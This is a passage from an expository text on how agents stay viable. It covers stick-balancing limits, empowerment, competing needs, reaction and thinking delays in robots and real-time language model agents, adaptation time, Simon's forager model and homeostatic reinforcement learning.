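Let $a$ be the greatest acceleration the hand can manage in either direction. Once $z$ exceeds $a/g$, the bracket is positive whatever the hand does, so $z$ goes on growing and the stick falls. The same holds on the other side. The agent can therefore recover only if

$$\left|\theta + \frac{\dot\theta}{\lambda}\right| < \frac{a}{g}.$$

With $a = 3$ m/s², the limit is about 0.31 radians, or 17.5 degrees, for a stick that starts from rest. Without the small-tilt assumption, it is 17 degrees. Beyond that angle, even an agent with perfect sensors and unlimited time to plan would drop the stick.

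An agent can't judge from tilt alone whether a stick is recoverable, because the stick's motion also matters. A half-metre stick tilted by 0.2 radians and falling at 0.6 radians a second has $z = 0.34$, so it can't be recovered, although its tilt is well under the limit. The same stick at 0.4 radians, swinging back towards upright at the same speed, has $z = 0.26$ and is recoverable, although its tilt is over the limit.

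When the stick starts from rest, its limiting angle does not depend on its length. A broom and a pencil therefore have the same limiting angle, although the pencil is harder to balance.

The inequality defines the stick's viable region, as long as the hand has room to move. As with the robot and its charger, an agent inside the region may still not survive under the rule it follows. Favez, Mullhaupt and colleagues, in *A Globally Stabilising Controller under Saturated Input for Linear Planar Systems*, studied systems like the stick, which combine one quantity that grows if left alone with another that decays. Whether recovery is possible depends only on the growing quantity. They simulated four controllers from a starting point inside the limit, and three brought the system back. The fourth, a standard design that weighs both quantities in fixed proportions, failed. The decaying quantity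 was large at the start, so this controller reacted mainly to that and pushed the growing quantity the wrong way at full force. The researchers' own controller gives the decaying quantity less weight as the growing one nears its limit.

Stein (2003), a control engineer, wanted his profession to take such limits more seriously. He warned that any controlled system with an unstable part is "only locally stable", meaning it recovers from small disturbances but not from every larger one. One of his examples was a Gripen fighter prototype that crashed on landing in 1989.

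### Counting what an agent can bring about

Requisite variety compares an agent's responses with a given set of disturbances. Sometimes an analyst wants to know how much an agent can do in general, before anyone has decided what it should do. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure for this in 2005, which they called *empowerment*. It is the most information that an agent's next $n$ actions can send to its later sensor readings:

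$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\, O_{t+n} \mid s).$$

Here $s$ is the current state and $O_{t+n}$ is the reading after the last action. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, not what it usually does. If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can produce.

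A robot on a grid of square cells can sense which cell it is in, and at each step it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. In three steps it has $5^3 = 125$ possible sequences of actions, but many of them end in the same cell. In the open it can reach 25 cells, which gives it an empowerment of 4.6 bits. In the corner of a room it can reach 10 (3.3 bits), and in a corridor one cell wide only 7 (2.8 bits). The robot's wheels are the same in all three places, so empowerment depends on the agent's situation as well as on the agent.

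Empowerment also depends on the sensors. If the robot in the open can sense only its east-west position, it can distinguish just 7 outcomes, and its empowerment falls to that of the robot in the corridor. Unreliable effectors lower empowerment too. On an icy floor, a robot that can go left or right but slides the wrong way one time in ten has 0.53 bits of empowerment over one step instead of 1 bit.

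The number of steps, $n$, can change which of two positions gives an agent more empowerment. A robot in the middle of a closed closet, three cells by three, can reach 5 cells in one step, while a robot in a long corridor, one step from a large hall, can reach only 3. Over ten steps, the robot in the closet can reach 9 cells, or 3.2 bits, while the one in the corridor can reach 111 cells across the corridor and hall, or 6.8 bits. An agent that maximised empowerment over one step would prefer the closet. Christov-Moore and colleagues likewise expect short-term and long-term empowerment to lead to different actions.

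Empowerment does not depend on the agent's goals. If the charger is in the corner, a robot that only maximises empowerment has a reason to leave it for the middle of the room. The measure also leaves out energy use, so a cell that takes the last of the battery to reach counts the same as an adjacent one.

Christov-Moore and colleagues see empowerment as a route to survival partly because an agent in a terminal state has none: whatever it tries, the result is the same. But empowerment can stay high as an agent approaches that state. The robot from the earlier example, 200 metres from its charger with enough energy for 150, still has its full 4.6 bits over the next three steps in an open warehouse. Its empowerment falls to zero only if $n$ is large enough to reach the point where the battery is flat and its sensors will give no readings, whatever it does now. Looking that far ahead takes a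 lot of computation, since there are about 95 trillion sequences to check for just 20 steps.

### One body, several needs

The options in such a count are alternatives, because the robot has one set of wheels and can end up in only one cell. This becomes a problem when it has more than one need. McFarland described an animal's activities as competing for control of the same muscles. A dove that is hungry and thirsty cannot peck at seed and drink at once, so it has to put one off. Switching from one to the other also takes time and energy, because the dove has to walk from the seed to the water, which relieves neither need.

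Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward*, describe a small humanoid robot that must manage an energy deficit and a hydration deficit. Each grows by 0.4 points a second, and the robot "dies" if either reaches 100. Red balls serve as food and green balls as drink, and each bite takes 10 points off the matching deficit. If both deficits start at 20 and the robot finds nothing, it lasts 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The robot can run behaviours together unless they make incompatible demands on the same part of the body, so its head can track a ball while its legs walk towards it.

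The obvious rule of serving the larger deficit can be fatal with these figures. Suppose the food and drink are 20 seconds' walk apart, a bite takes one second, and the robot starts beside the food with a hunger of 22 and a thirst of 20. After one bite, thirst is the larger deficit, so the robot walks to the drink. After one bite there, hunger is larger again, and the robot walks back. Each walk and bite adds 16.8 points to the combined deficits and removes only 10. The robot dies after about eight minutes, even though food and drink are unlimited.

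A little persistence prevents this wasteful alternation, which roboticists call dithering. If the robot switches only when the other deficit is more than 5 points larger, which is half the value of one bite, it soon settles into taking two bites per visit. Each trip then adds 17.6 points of deficit and the two bites remove 20, so the robot survives.

How long the robot should stick with one activity depends on how much it loses by switching. If the two balls lay side by side, it could alternate after every bite and lose almost nothing. When they are far apart, it should stay longer at each, but it can't always wait until it has finished. The 20-second walk adds 8 points to its thirst, so it must leave the food before its thirst reaches 92, however hungry it still is.

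Lewis and Cañamero gave a robot something like persistence by simulating pleasure. When the robot starts to eat, it releases a simulated hormone that gives more weight to the food and drink it can see. The food ball in front of it looks largest, which encourages it to continue a meal that is going well. They found that pleasure could improve the robot's viability and flexibility, even when the pleasure did not depend on satisfying a need.

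Some tasks need the same effector at the same time, so an agent can't alternate between them. For example, a motorised cart that balances a stick while an operator steers it must use one motor continuously for both. To accelerate steadily at 1 m/s², the cart must let the stick lean forward by about 0.10 radians. If the cart can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s², it can't recover the stick once it leans past 0.31 radians. The steady acceleration therefore uses a third of the available lean, and a harsher command could use the rest.

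Åkesson and Åström (2005), in *Manual Control and Stabilization of an Inverted Pendulum*, designed a controller for such a cart around the set of states from which it can still recover. The controller follows the operator's constant speed commands while keeping the pendulum up. *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018) explicitly gives the operator's task lower priority than safety. In one simulated test, the operator's command would have taken a pendulum just past its "point of no return". The safety controller braked at full strength, and the pendulum stopped inside the safe region without completing the command.

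## Working out whether the agent can act in time

A hand that can accelerate the base of a balanced stick at 3 m/s² can recover a lean of about 17 degrees if it moves at once. Real hands respond after a *delay*, which is the time between an event and the effect of the agent's response to it. The stick falls uncorrected during the delay, so the quantity $z$, which determines whether the stick is recoverable, grows in proportion to $e^{\lambda t}$. For a half-metre stick and a delay of 0.2 seconds, $z$ grows by a factor of 2.4, which reduces the largest recoverable lean from about 17 degrees to about 7.

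An agent's delays can differ greatly in length. A robot vacuum cleaner might have a reaction time of a fifth of a second to stop at the stairs, a thinking time of three seconds to plan a route round a new sofa, and an adaptation time of a month to learn which rooms get dirty. An analyst should work these out separately because they have different remedies. A faster processor shortens the planning, but it does little for wheels that brake slowly and doesn't speed up learning that has to wait a week for dirt to build up.

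### Reaction time

Suppose an agent senses a stick's tilt and tilt rate perfectly but responds to both $\tau$ seconds late. The stick then follows

$$\ddot\theta(t) = \lambda^2\theta(t) - p\,\theta(t-\tau) - d\,\dot\theta(t-\tau),$$

where $\lambda^2 = g/L$ as before, $p$ is the strength of the response to tilt, and $d$ is the strength of the response to tilt rate. If the stick moves little during the delay, the old readings are roughly $\theta - \tau\dot\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2\ddot\theta$ and $\dot\theta - \tau\ddot\theta$. Substituting these gives

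$$\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}p\tau^2 - d\tau\right)\ddot\theta + (d - p\tau)\,\dot\theta + (p - \lambda^2)\,\theta = 0.$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with the three brackets as its mass, friction and stiffness. The stiffness has to be positive, so $p$ must exceed $\lambda^2$. Otherwise, the agent pushes less strongly than gravity pulls, and any steady lean grows. The stick then settles upright only if the other two brackets are positive as well, which means

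$$p\tau < d < \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{p\tau}{2}.$$

If $d$ is too small, the agent does not make up for the age of its tilt reading. If $d$ is too large, the agent overcorrects, because its reading of the tilt rate is old too. There is room for $d$ between the two bounds only if $p < 2/\tau^2$. Since $p$ must also exceed $g/L$, the agent can balance the stick only if

$$\tau < \sqrt{\frac{2L}{g}}.$$

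The exact equation gives the same limit. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, state it for a uniform stick, taking $L$ as two thirds of the stick's length. The right-hand side is the time a ball takes to fall a distance $L$, so the agent has to respond before a ball dropped from the height of the mass would land. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the agent cannot balance point-mass sticks shorter than about 0.20 metres or uniform sticks shorter than about 0.29 metres.

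Kovacs and colleagues tested the limit on 27 people, who used a computer mouse to balance a simulated stick on a screen. A length counted as manageable if the person kept the stick within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. The participants took 227 milliseconds on average to press a button when a light flashed, and 270 milliseconds to correct the stick after it had vanished from the screen and reappeared. The equipment added another 122 milliseconds, about 50 of them from a filter that smoothed the noisy mouse signal. Adding this to the 270 milliseconds gives a total delay of about 0.39 seconds, and the shortest stick that can be balanced with that delay is 1.1 metres long.

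The experimenters then added up to 0.3 seconds of delay, in steps of 0.05 seconds. The limit implies that the shortest manageable stick should grow with the square of the delay. Its length followed this pattern closely for 21 of the 27 people, but everyone needed a stick longer than the limiting length. We should expect this, because at that length only one combination of $p$ and $d$ works, and nobody's control is that exact. In the model used by Kovacs and colleagues, a stick has to be about 2.4 times the limiting length for the agent to tolerate a 10 per cent error in its response to tilt.

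Either delay or too little information could explain why people find short sticks hard to balance, and the experiment also helps to separate the two. Adding delay did not change how much information the screen showed, yet people needed longer sticks. Delay alone therefore makes balancing harder, although a shortage of information may do so too.

People seem to work close to the delay limit when they balance real sticks. *Noise and Financial Stylized Facts* describes an experiment in which six people practised balancing sticks of 39 and 62 centimetres on a fingertip. After two hours, three of them still could not keep a stick up for 20 seconds. The delay limits for uniform sticks of those lengths are 0.23 and 0.29 seconds, close to the reaction times of 0.23 to 0.27 seconds in the mouse experiment.

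In principle, an agent that remembers its recent commands and has a good model of the stick can get around the limit by working out the present tilt from an old reading and responding to that. Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, treated control with and without prediction as candidate explanations of what people do, and compared simulations of each with recordings of 31 people balancing a 90-centimetre stick. Prediction does not help with a push that arrives during the delay, because the agent has no reading of it yet.

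Delay also makes other weaknesses more serious. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) calculates that balance becomes more fragile as the delay gets longer and the point of gaze gets lower. Balancing a long stick while looking at a low point on it is much harder than balancing a shorter stick while looking at its tip. Weight makes no difference, so a 20-kilogram gym bar is no harder to balance than a light stick of the same length. If a robot keeps dropping the stick, its designer should probably check where the camera is pointing before buying a faster processor.

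### Thinking time

A reflex should be as fast as possible, but a decision may improve if the agent spends longer on it. In the late 1980s the computer scientists Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, and separately Eric Horvitz, studied algorithms that an agent can stop at any moment and that give better answers the longer they run. Dean and Boddy called them *anytime algorithms*. A route planner is an anytime algorithm if it starts with any usable route to the charger and keeps shortening it, but not if it returns nothing until it has proved its route the shortest.

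Suppose that an answer's quality after $t$ seconds is $1 - e^{-t/2}$, where 0 stands for what the agent would do without thinking and 1 for the best possible action. If waiting costs $c$ per second, the net value is

$$V(t) = 1 - e^{-t/2} - ct.$$

Further thinking is worthwhile as long as the quality is rising faster than $c$. The quality rises at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-t/2}$, so the best time to stop is

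$$t^* = 2\ln\frac{1}{2c}$$

for any $c$ below 0.5. At a cost of 0.1 per second, the agent should think for 3.2 seconds. Its answer then has a quality of 0.8, and the net value is 0.48. If it thinks for ten seconds, the quality rises to 0.99 but the waiting costs 1, so it would have done slightly better not to think at all. At a cost of 0.5 per second, even the first instant of thought gains no more than it costs, and the agent should act at once.

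The harm from waiting does not always grow steadily. A robot rolling towards a staircase can safely keep thinking until the last moment when it can still stop, but after that it may fall. It should therefore think until shortly before that moment, using an algorithm that will have some answer ready by then. In either case, the agent needs a rough idea of how fast its answers improve and how fast the situation is getting worse. Designers can measure the rate of improvement in advance, but how fast the situation worsens often depends on what is happening at the time.

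Language models face the same trade-off on a scale of seconds. Yu (2026), in *LOLPlay*, had models play *League of Legends*, a fast battle game, from screenshots while the game kept running as they reasoned. At low reasoning effort, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7.5 seconds per request and completed 9 of 36 tasks. At high effort it took 16.7 seconds and completed 6, partly because it had time for only 27 rounds of decisions per task instead of 44. The difference is only three tasks, with one run per task at each setting, but none of the three models did better at high effort than at low. Two experienced human players completed all 36 tasks.

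*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of time pressure by running the same games live and with a pause for each reply. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to reply, while Jev, a model that only scores a given list of choices, took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol outscored Jev in five of the six types of game when the games were paused, but when they ran live it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. In one game of Snake, a model chose to turn left, which was safe when it began its reply. The reply took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moved every 667, so it was a square further down by the time it turned, and the turn killed it. Several models faster than Jev scored only about half as much, so speed alone was not enough.

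The best amount of time to spend thinking changes from moment to moment, so a fixed allowance will often be wrong. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to decide when to stop reasoning, using versions of Frogger and Snake that kept running while it reasoned. They measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one after another. The game advanced every 400 tokens at the lowest time pressure and every 50 at the highest. A model trained in games that waited for it lost at least 97 per cent of its reward as the pressure rose. The model trained in real time lost 18 per cent on familiar tasks and 31 per cent on an unfamiliar one. A third model, trained to act without reasoning, was unaffected by time pressure but did no better than the real-time model even at the highest pressure, so a little reasoning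 was still worth the time in these games.

### Computing and acting at the same time

An agent that computes and acts by turns leaves its body idle, or repeating its last action, whenever it computes. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, work out what this costs a learning agent. They use *regret*, the reward that the agent misses compared with an ideal agent that takes the best action at every step, and split it into three parts:

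$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{learn}} + \Delta_{\text{inaction}} + \Delta_{\text{delay}}.$$

The agent misses some reward because it is still learning, some because it takes no action at some steps, and some because it acts on old observations.

If an agent's neural network needs five time steps to choose an action and makes one choice at a time, the agent acts on its choice on one step in five. On the other four, it does something preset, such as standing still. If the preset behaviour is never the best choice, this inaction loss continues however much the agent learns. Running five copies of the network, started one step apart, removes the loss because a new action arrives at every step. However, each action still responds to the world as it was five steps earlier.

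How much this delay harms performance depends on how predictable the world is. In the worst case, the performance loss per action grows at least in proportion to $1 - p^n$, where $n$ is the delay in steps and $p$ is the probability of the most likely next state in the least predictable situation. For a delay of five steps, $1 - p^n$ is 5 per cent if $p$ is 0.99 and 67 per cent if $p$ is 0.8. It is zero in a fully predictable world.

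Riemer and colleagues tested staggered copies on video games running at their normal speed of about 60 frames a second. In Tetris, networks that chose one action at a time did no better than random play, even at the smallest size of a million parameters. With staggering, networks of a billion parameters scored much higher. Agents beat the human score despite long delays in Krull, a fairly predictable Atari game, but struggled in Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably.

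The number of copies needed grows in proportion to the computing time, and each copy in these experiments had its own processor. On a battery-powered robot, five copies would take roughly five times the computing power, so the energy budget may not allow them. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an arrangement that takes less computing power, in which the layers of a single network work like an assembly line, all computing at once on different observations. This also removes the inaction loss, but each observation must still pass through every layer, so the delay remains.

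Another option is to run a fast model alongside a slow one. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a planner reasons at length while a reactive model chooses each move from the latest observation and the planner's unfinished reasoning. The paper tests this design on three games, scored from 0 to 1. Cutting the time per step to an eighth lowered the planner's score from 0.92 to 0.05 when it ran alone, but lowered the pair's score only from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive model alone acted in time, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder, while the pair's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

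The same design did much worse when Schneider and colleagues built it from their small model, averaging 18 per cent of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks. They think this is because the small model had trained only in games that waited for it to act. If they are right, running two models in parallel does not make up for a lack of training under time pressure.

### Robots that keep moving

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. According to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), these models typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to run, which is too slow to run them before every movement. Each run therefore produces a *chunk*, a short sequence of future movements. In the simplest arrangement, the robot carries out part of a chunk, then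 stops and waits for the next one. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 20 movements a second with a model that takes 150 milliseconds to run. After every eight movements, the robot stands still for the time it would take to make three more, so it is still 27 per cent of the time.

The robot can avoid the pauses by computing the next chunk while it carries out the current one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a robot model that can run with or without the pauses and takes 80 milliseconds to compute a chunk. Without the pauses, the next chunk may conflict with the current one. If the old chunk takes an arm over an obstacle and the new one, computed from a fresh image, takes it underneath, switching halfway jerks the arm violently.

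*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) solves this by fixing the movements that the robot is certain to make before the new chunk is ready. The model then generates the rest to fit, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. A two-armed robot used this method to strike a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds, and made the same motion 20 per cent faster than when it stopped and waited. Physical Intelligence, which developed the method, says it sped up every task the company tried.

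A robot that speeds up by computing while it moves must keep track of how much of each plan it has already carried out. When Chen combined an existing speed-up method with computing on the move, the robot lost track of this, and successes in simulation fell from 45 out of 50 to 20. Counting the planned movements correctly raised successes to 47. Chen's full method produced 33 per cent more successes per unit of time than the best practical rival with one model, and 104 per cent more with another.

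In tests where the surroundings changed, Chen's method was 38 per cent better than stopping and waiting, but only about as good as computing on the move at normal speed. This is unsurprising, since carrying out an old plan faster doesn't make it more up to date.

*FASTER* (2026) also notes that work on smooth motion has often neglected reaction to new events. Suppose the robot in Chen's example computes while moving and takes a new image every eight steps. If an event happens just after one image, the next image comes 400 milliseconds later, and the model takes another 150 milliseconds to process it. The robot moves smoothly throughout but takes 0.55 seconds to respond. In that time the $z$ of a half-metre stick grows by a factor of 11, so the robot could not recover the stick from a lean of more than about 1.5 degrees.

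*FutureRTC* (2026) has the robot forecast the situation when its next movements will begin, and plan for that. As with the stick, this helps with changes that the robot can foresee. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) proposes separate layers to handle sudden changes. A fast controller keeps the body stable without waiting for the large model to finish reasoning. A separate monitor watches for events such as a person walking into the workspace, and can stop the robot or interrupt the model. If a user says "not the red cup, the blue one" during a grasp, the robot has to confirm that its arm has stopped before it starts the new plan. Grid Robotics offers this as a design to aim for, so it is evidence of what engineers think is necessary but doesn't show how well the design works.

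### Adaptation time

Quick reactions and good plans won't help if the agent's behaviour rule has stopped working, for example because someone has wired a motor backwards. The agent then has to find new settings. Ashby's ultrastable machines tried settings at random, and Ashby worked out how the search time grows with the number of variables that have to settle.

Suppose each of $N$ variables has a chance $p$ of becoming stable in any given second. In Ashby's example, $N$ is 1,000 and $p$ is one half. If all the variables must become stable in the same second, the average wait is $1/p^N$ seconds. If they become stable one after another, it is $N/p$ seconds. If they become stable independently and each then stays stable, each variable takes $1/p$ seconds on average, and the system takes as long as its slowest variable.

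| How the variables settle | Time printed in 1952 | Time by calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | $3 \times 10^{291}$ centuries | $3 \times 10^{291}$ centuries |
| One after another | about 8 minutes | 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) |
| Independently | about half a second | about 11 seconds |

Two of the printed times are wrong, apparently because Ashby multiplied by one half where his formulas divide by it. His half-second figure also omits the wait for the slowest variable. Since about half of the unsettled variables settle each second, it takes about ten seconds to go from 1,000 unsettled variables to one. These errors don't change his conclusion, because an agent might well have 33 minutes but could not have $10^{291}$ centuries.

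The same problem arises when one group of settings has to suit several environments. Ashby supposed that a random group has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given environment, and that finding one for a single environment takes a second. Finding one that suits three would then take 100 seconds, and one that suits twenty would take about three billion centuries. Ashby considered success at the millionth trial equivalent to failure.

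An agent can adapt much faster if its parts can learn separately and keep what they have learned. Ashby cites an experiment in which the experimenter fed one side of a sea anemone's mouth alternately with meat and with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight to ten trials, that side took only the meat, but the other side still accepted both. Separate learning protects each part from the others' mistakes, but here it also meant that each side had to learn to reject the paper for itself.

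Some tasks are harder to divide into parts that the agent can learn one at a time. To balance a stick, it has to respond to both tilt and tilt rate, and neither response works alone. If it searches at random for 11 seconds, the stick will fall before the search finishes. In general, the agent has to find new settings before its essential variables pass from a warning limit to a fatal one. If it can't, it needs an environment where it can fail and try again, or it has to learn at some other time.

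Both recent studies of games against the clock found ways to do the slow learning in advance. Schneider and colleagues started training with plenty of time per move and gradually reduced it. On familiar Snake tasks at the highest time pressure, this raised the score from 0.60 to 0.85. Pan and colleagues used the slow GPT-6.1-sol to teach the fast Jev. Between games, the teacher studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote short instructions for Jev. Two rounds of teaching raised Jev's average score from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game, and Jev never had to wait for the teacher during play.

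The practice was essential. When the teacher only read the records of failed games and wrote advice, one round brought no improvement. One round in which the teacher could also test its corrections, and Jev could try them at full speed, raised the score to 19.4. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of practice relies on saved states or resettable environments, which a physical robot may not have. A robot learning to stop at the top of a staircase would have to practise in a simulator, or with someone standing by to catch it.

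## Choosing a behaviour rule when all the limits apply at once

When several limits apply at once, an analyst has to work out which one is worth relaxing and what the agent should do while they all stay in place. A bigger battery, for example, does little for a robot that never finds its charger. Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, contains a model small enough to examine both questions. He wanted to know how simple an organism's way of choosing could be and still produce the broad features of adaptive behaviour.

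The organism needs only food. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2016) describes its rule, which is to explore until its energy rises above a certain level and then rest. In the branching version of the model, $d$ paths lead on from every junction and never rejoin. A random fraction $p$ of the junctions have food. The organism sees $v$ moves ahead and starves after $H$ moves without a meal. When it sees food it goes straight there, and otherwise it takes any path.

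Each move brings into view the junctions exactly $v$ moves ahead, and there are $d^v$ of them. The chance that none has food is $(1-p)^{d^v}$. Food that comes into view after more than $H-v$ moves is too far away to reach in time, so the organism gets $H-v$ useful looks. The chance that it starves is therefore

$$Q = (1-p)^{(H-v)d^v}.$$

Suppose one junction in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead on from each junction, and the organism can see two moves ahead and go 100 moves without eating.

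| Change | Junctions seen in time | Chance of starving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,800 | 0.38 |
| Food twice as common | 9,800 | 0.14 |
| Store doubled to 200 moves | 19,800 | 0.14 |
| One more move of sight | 97,000 | 0.00006 |

These are the chances for a single search, but the organism has to search again after every meal. On average it would starve on about its third search with the original figures, on its seventh with the doubled store, and on about its 16,000th with the extra move of sight. To do as well with a bigger store alone, it would need to store enough energy for 972 moves.

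### Finding the binding limit

A limit is binding if relaxing it would change the agent's best behaviour. For Simon's organism, the only decision that can change this way is when to stop resting and start looking.

Suppose the agent's energy store holds 100 moves, resting uses as much energy as moving, and the agent will accept a one in a thousand chance of starving before its next meal. To keep the risk that low, it has to see about 69,000 junctions. If it can see three moves ahead, this takes 70 moves, and reaching the food takes up to three more. It can therefore rest until it has 73 moves of energy left, which gives it 27 moves of rest. If it can see only two moves ahead, it would need almost 700 moves, so it should start looking straight after its meal. This would be true even if its store held 200 moves, so sight is the binding limit in this maze.

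Which improvement helps more depends on the maze as much as on the organism. Suppose the maze is instead an open floor of square cells, where the organism moves like a chess king and sees $v$ cells in every direction. A straight step now uncovers one new row of $2v+1$ cells, so an extra cell of sight adds only two cells to that row. If one cell in 500 has food, an organism with two cells of sight and a store of 100 moves again has a 0.38 chance of starving. This time doubling the store helps more, lowering the chance to 0.14, while an extra cell of sight lowers it to 0.26.

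*4.3 Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also finds that vision matters when food is rare, and that fairly direct movement makes the search more efficient. A forager that wanders keeps looking at ground it has already seen. Callebaut (2007) recalls in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* that Simon compared an agent's abilities and its environment to the two blades of scissors. The comparison fits here because an engineer must know the robot's environment as well as its specifications to tell which of its limits is binding.

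So far, we have assumed that sight uses no energy. Suppose instead that the store holds 100 units of energy, each move uses one unit, and examining each new junction in the maze uses 0.001 units. The organism with three moves of sight now uses two units per move, which halves its range, but its chance of starving is still only 0.009, against 0.41 with two moves of sight. If examining a junction uses 0.02 units, the longer sight raises the total to 21 units per move. A full store then lasts fewer than five moves, and the chance of starving is 0.84, against 0.73 with the shorter sight. Above about 0.013 units per junction, the organism is more likely to starve with the longer sight than with the shorter.

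Relaxing one limit can also make another worth relaxing. *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* simulated prey that could plan by imagining up to 5,000 possible future states. In open surroundings, planning raised the prey's survival rate more when they could see a long way. Prey that see a predator only at the last moment gain little from planning, so a better planner would mostly waste energy until they had better eyes.

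### Several needs without a common scale

Real organisms need more than food. Economists would usually model such an organism with a utility function, which puts food, water and warmth on one scale so that the organism can work out how much water a meal is worth. Simon's 1956 model has no utility function. In his autobiography, *Models of my life*, he describes the model as showing how an organism could meet many needs "at a satisfactory level" without superhuman powers of computation.

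In a model of this kind, each need has its own store and its own level at which the organism starts looking. The organism then has to find time for all its needs rather than decide how much each is worth. The organism that can see three moves ahead, for example, rests for 27 moves before it starts looking for food. On average it sees food after about 10 moves and reaches it three moves later, so it spends about a third of its time getting food. If water is equally scarce and the organism looks for it separately, water takes another third, which leaves a third of its time free. It could not meet a fourth need of the same kind, whatever its utility function.

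Simon turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", about a man called Hugo who lives alone in a castle of long, windowless rooms. Each room has four or five glass doors leading onward, which lock behind him. He can see five or six rooms ahead through them, and occasionally one has a meal on a table. If each room has four doors and he can see five rooms ahead, each move shows him $4^5 = 1{,}024$ new rooms. He takes about ten minutes to walk through a room and usually sees a meal within an hour or two, so roughly one room in 6,000 to 12,000 has food.

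An agent can raise its standard for what is good enough as long as it has spare time. Hugo spends about three hours a day looking for dining rooms and has ten hours for wandering and daydreaming. One day he walks past a table with rye bread because he prefers white, and later he develops a taste for olives. His searches get longer, but at first they only use up idle time.

Adding up shares of time misses the danger that two needs can become urgent together. Suppose the organism has 73 moves of energy and 73 moves of water left when it starts looking for food and water, one after the other. It has to complete two searches in the time it had allowed for one, so its chance of failing is about one in 100, ten times the risk it had accepted. To get back to one in 1,000, it would have to start searching with 99 moves of each left, almost as soon as it had eaten and drunk. With a rule that took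 both stores into account, it could avoid most of this lost rest by starting early only when both were running low.

### Behaviour that depends on internal state

The biologists Alasdair Houston and John McNamara developed a method for finding such rules. They describe the animal by its internal state $x$, which might include its reserves of energy and water, and work out the best action for every state at every time. For an animal, they measure success by the number of offspring it can expect in future. For a robot, the analyst might use the chance that it is still running at the end of the job. The calculation starts at the end, where the value of each state is known, and works backwards:

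$$V_t(x) = \max_a \, E\left[V_{t+1}(x') \mid x, a\right].$$

Here $x'$ is the state that follows when the animal takes action $a$ in state $x$. Since $V_{t+1}$ already includes the best choices at all later times, the animal only has to compare its present options.

In this example, an animal can hold up to three units of reserves, uses one unit in each period and dies at zero. It can hide, which is safe but brings no food, or forage, which gives a predator a 5 per cent chance of killing it. If it forages and survives, it has an 80 per cent chance of finding two units of food and otherwise finds nothing. The table gives its best choice and its chance of being alive at the end.

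| Reserves | One period left | Two periods left | Three periods left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | Forage (0.76) | Forage (0.76) | Forage (0.69) |
| 2 units | Hide (1.00) | Forage (0.90) | Forage (0.90) |
| 3 units | Hide (1.00) | Hide (1.00) | Forage (0.93) |

With three periods left, even an animal with full reserves should forage. Its chance of surviving is 0.93 if it forages now, but 0.90 if it hides, because hiding leaves it with two units of reserves and two periods to go. An observer who ignored the animal's reserves and the time of day would see it hide on one occasion and risk foraging on another for no apparent reason.

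The method also works for animals that are uncertain about their environment. *An adaptive response to uncertainty can lead to weight gain* models an animal that can see whether food is abundant now but has to infer from changes in the food supply whether abundance is usual. If the human brain treats a diet as a food shortage, the model implies that attempts to diet can lead to weight gain.

Some of this inference may need almost no extra computation. *Trust your gut* compared foragers in a world where the food supply changed. One always knew the current supply. Another estimated it from its foraging experience using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities. A third ignored its experience and responded only to its own energy reserves, and it did almost as well as the one that used Bayes's theorem. An animal with plenty of fat has usually been finding plenty of food, so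 its reserves are a rough record of recent conditions. In this model, however, natural selection had tuned the response to reserves, and a robot whose designer guessed at the response might do much worse.

### Turning needs into rewards

To use Houston and McNamara's method, the analyst must know how the world works. An agent that doesn't know this can learn from rewards, provided it has a signal of how rewarding each outcome is. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive the reward from the agent's bodily needs. Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents learned this way.

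Each internal variable $h_i$ has a preferred value, or set point, $h_i^*$. The agent's *drive* is its distance from all the set points together, and an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it shortens this distance:

$$D(h) = \left(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1}).$$

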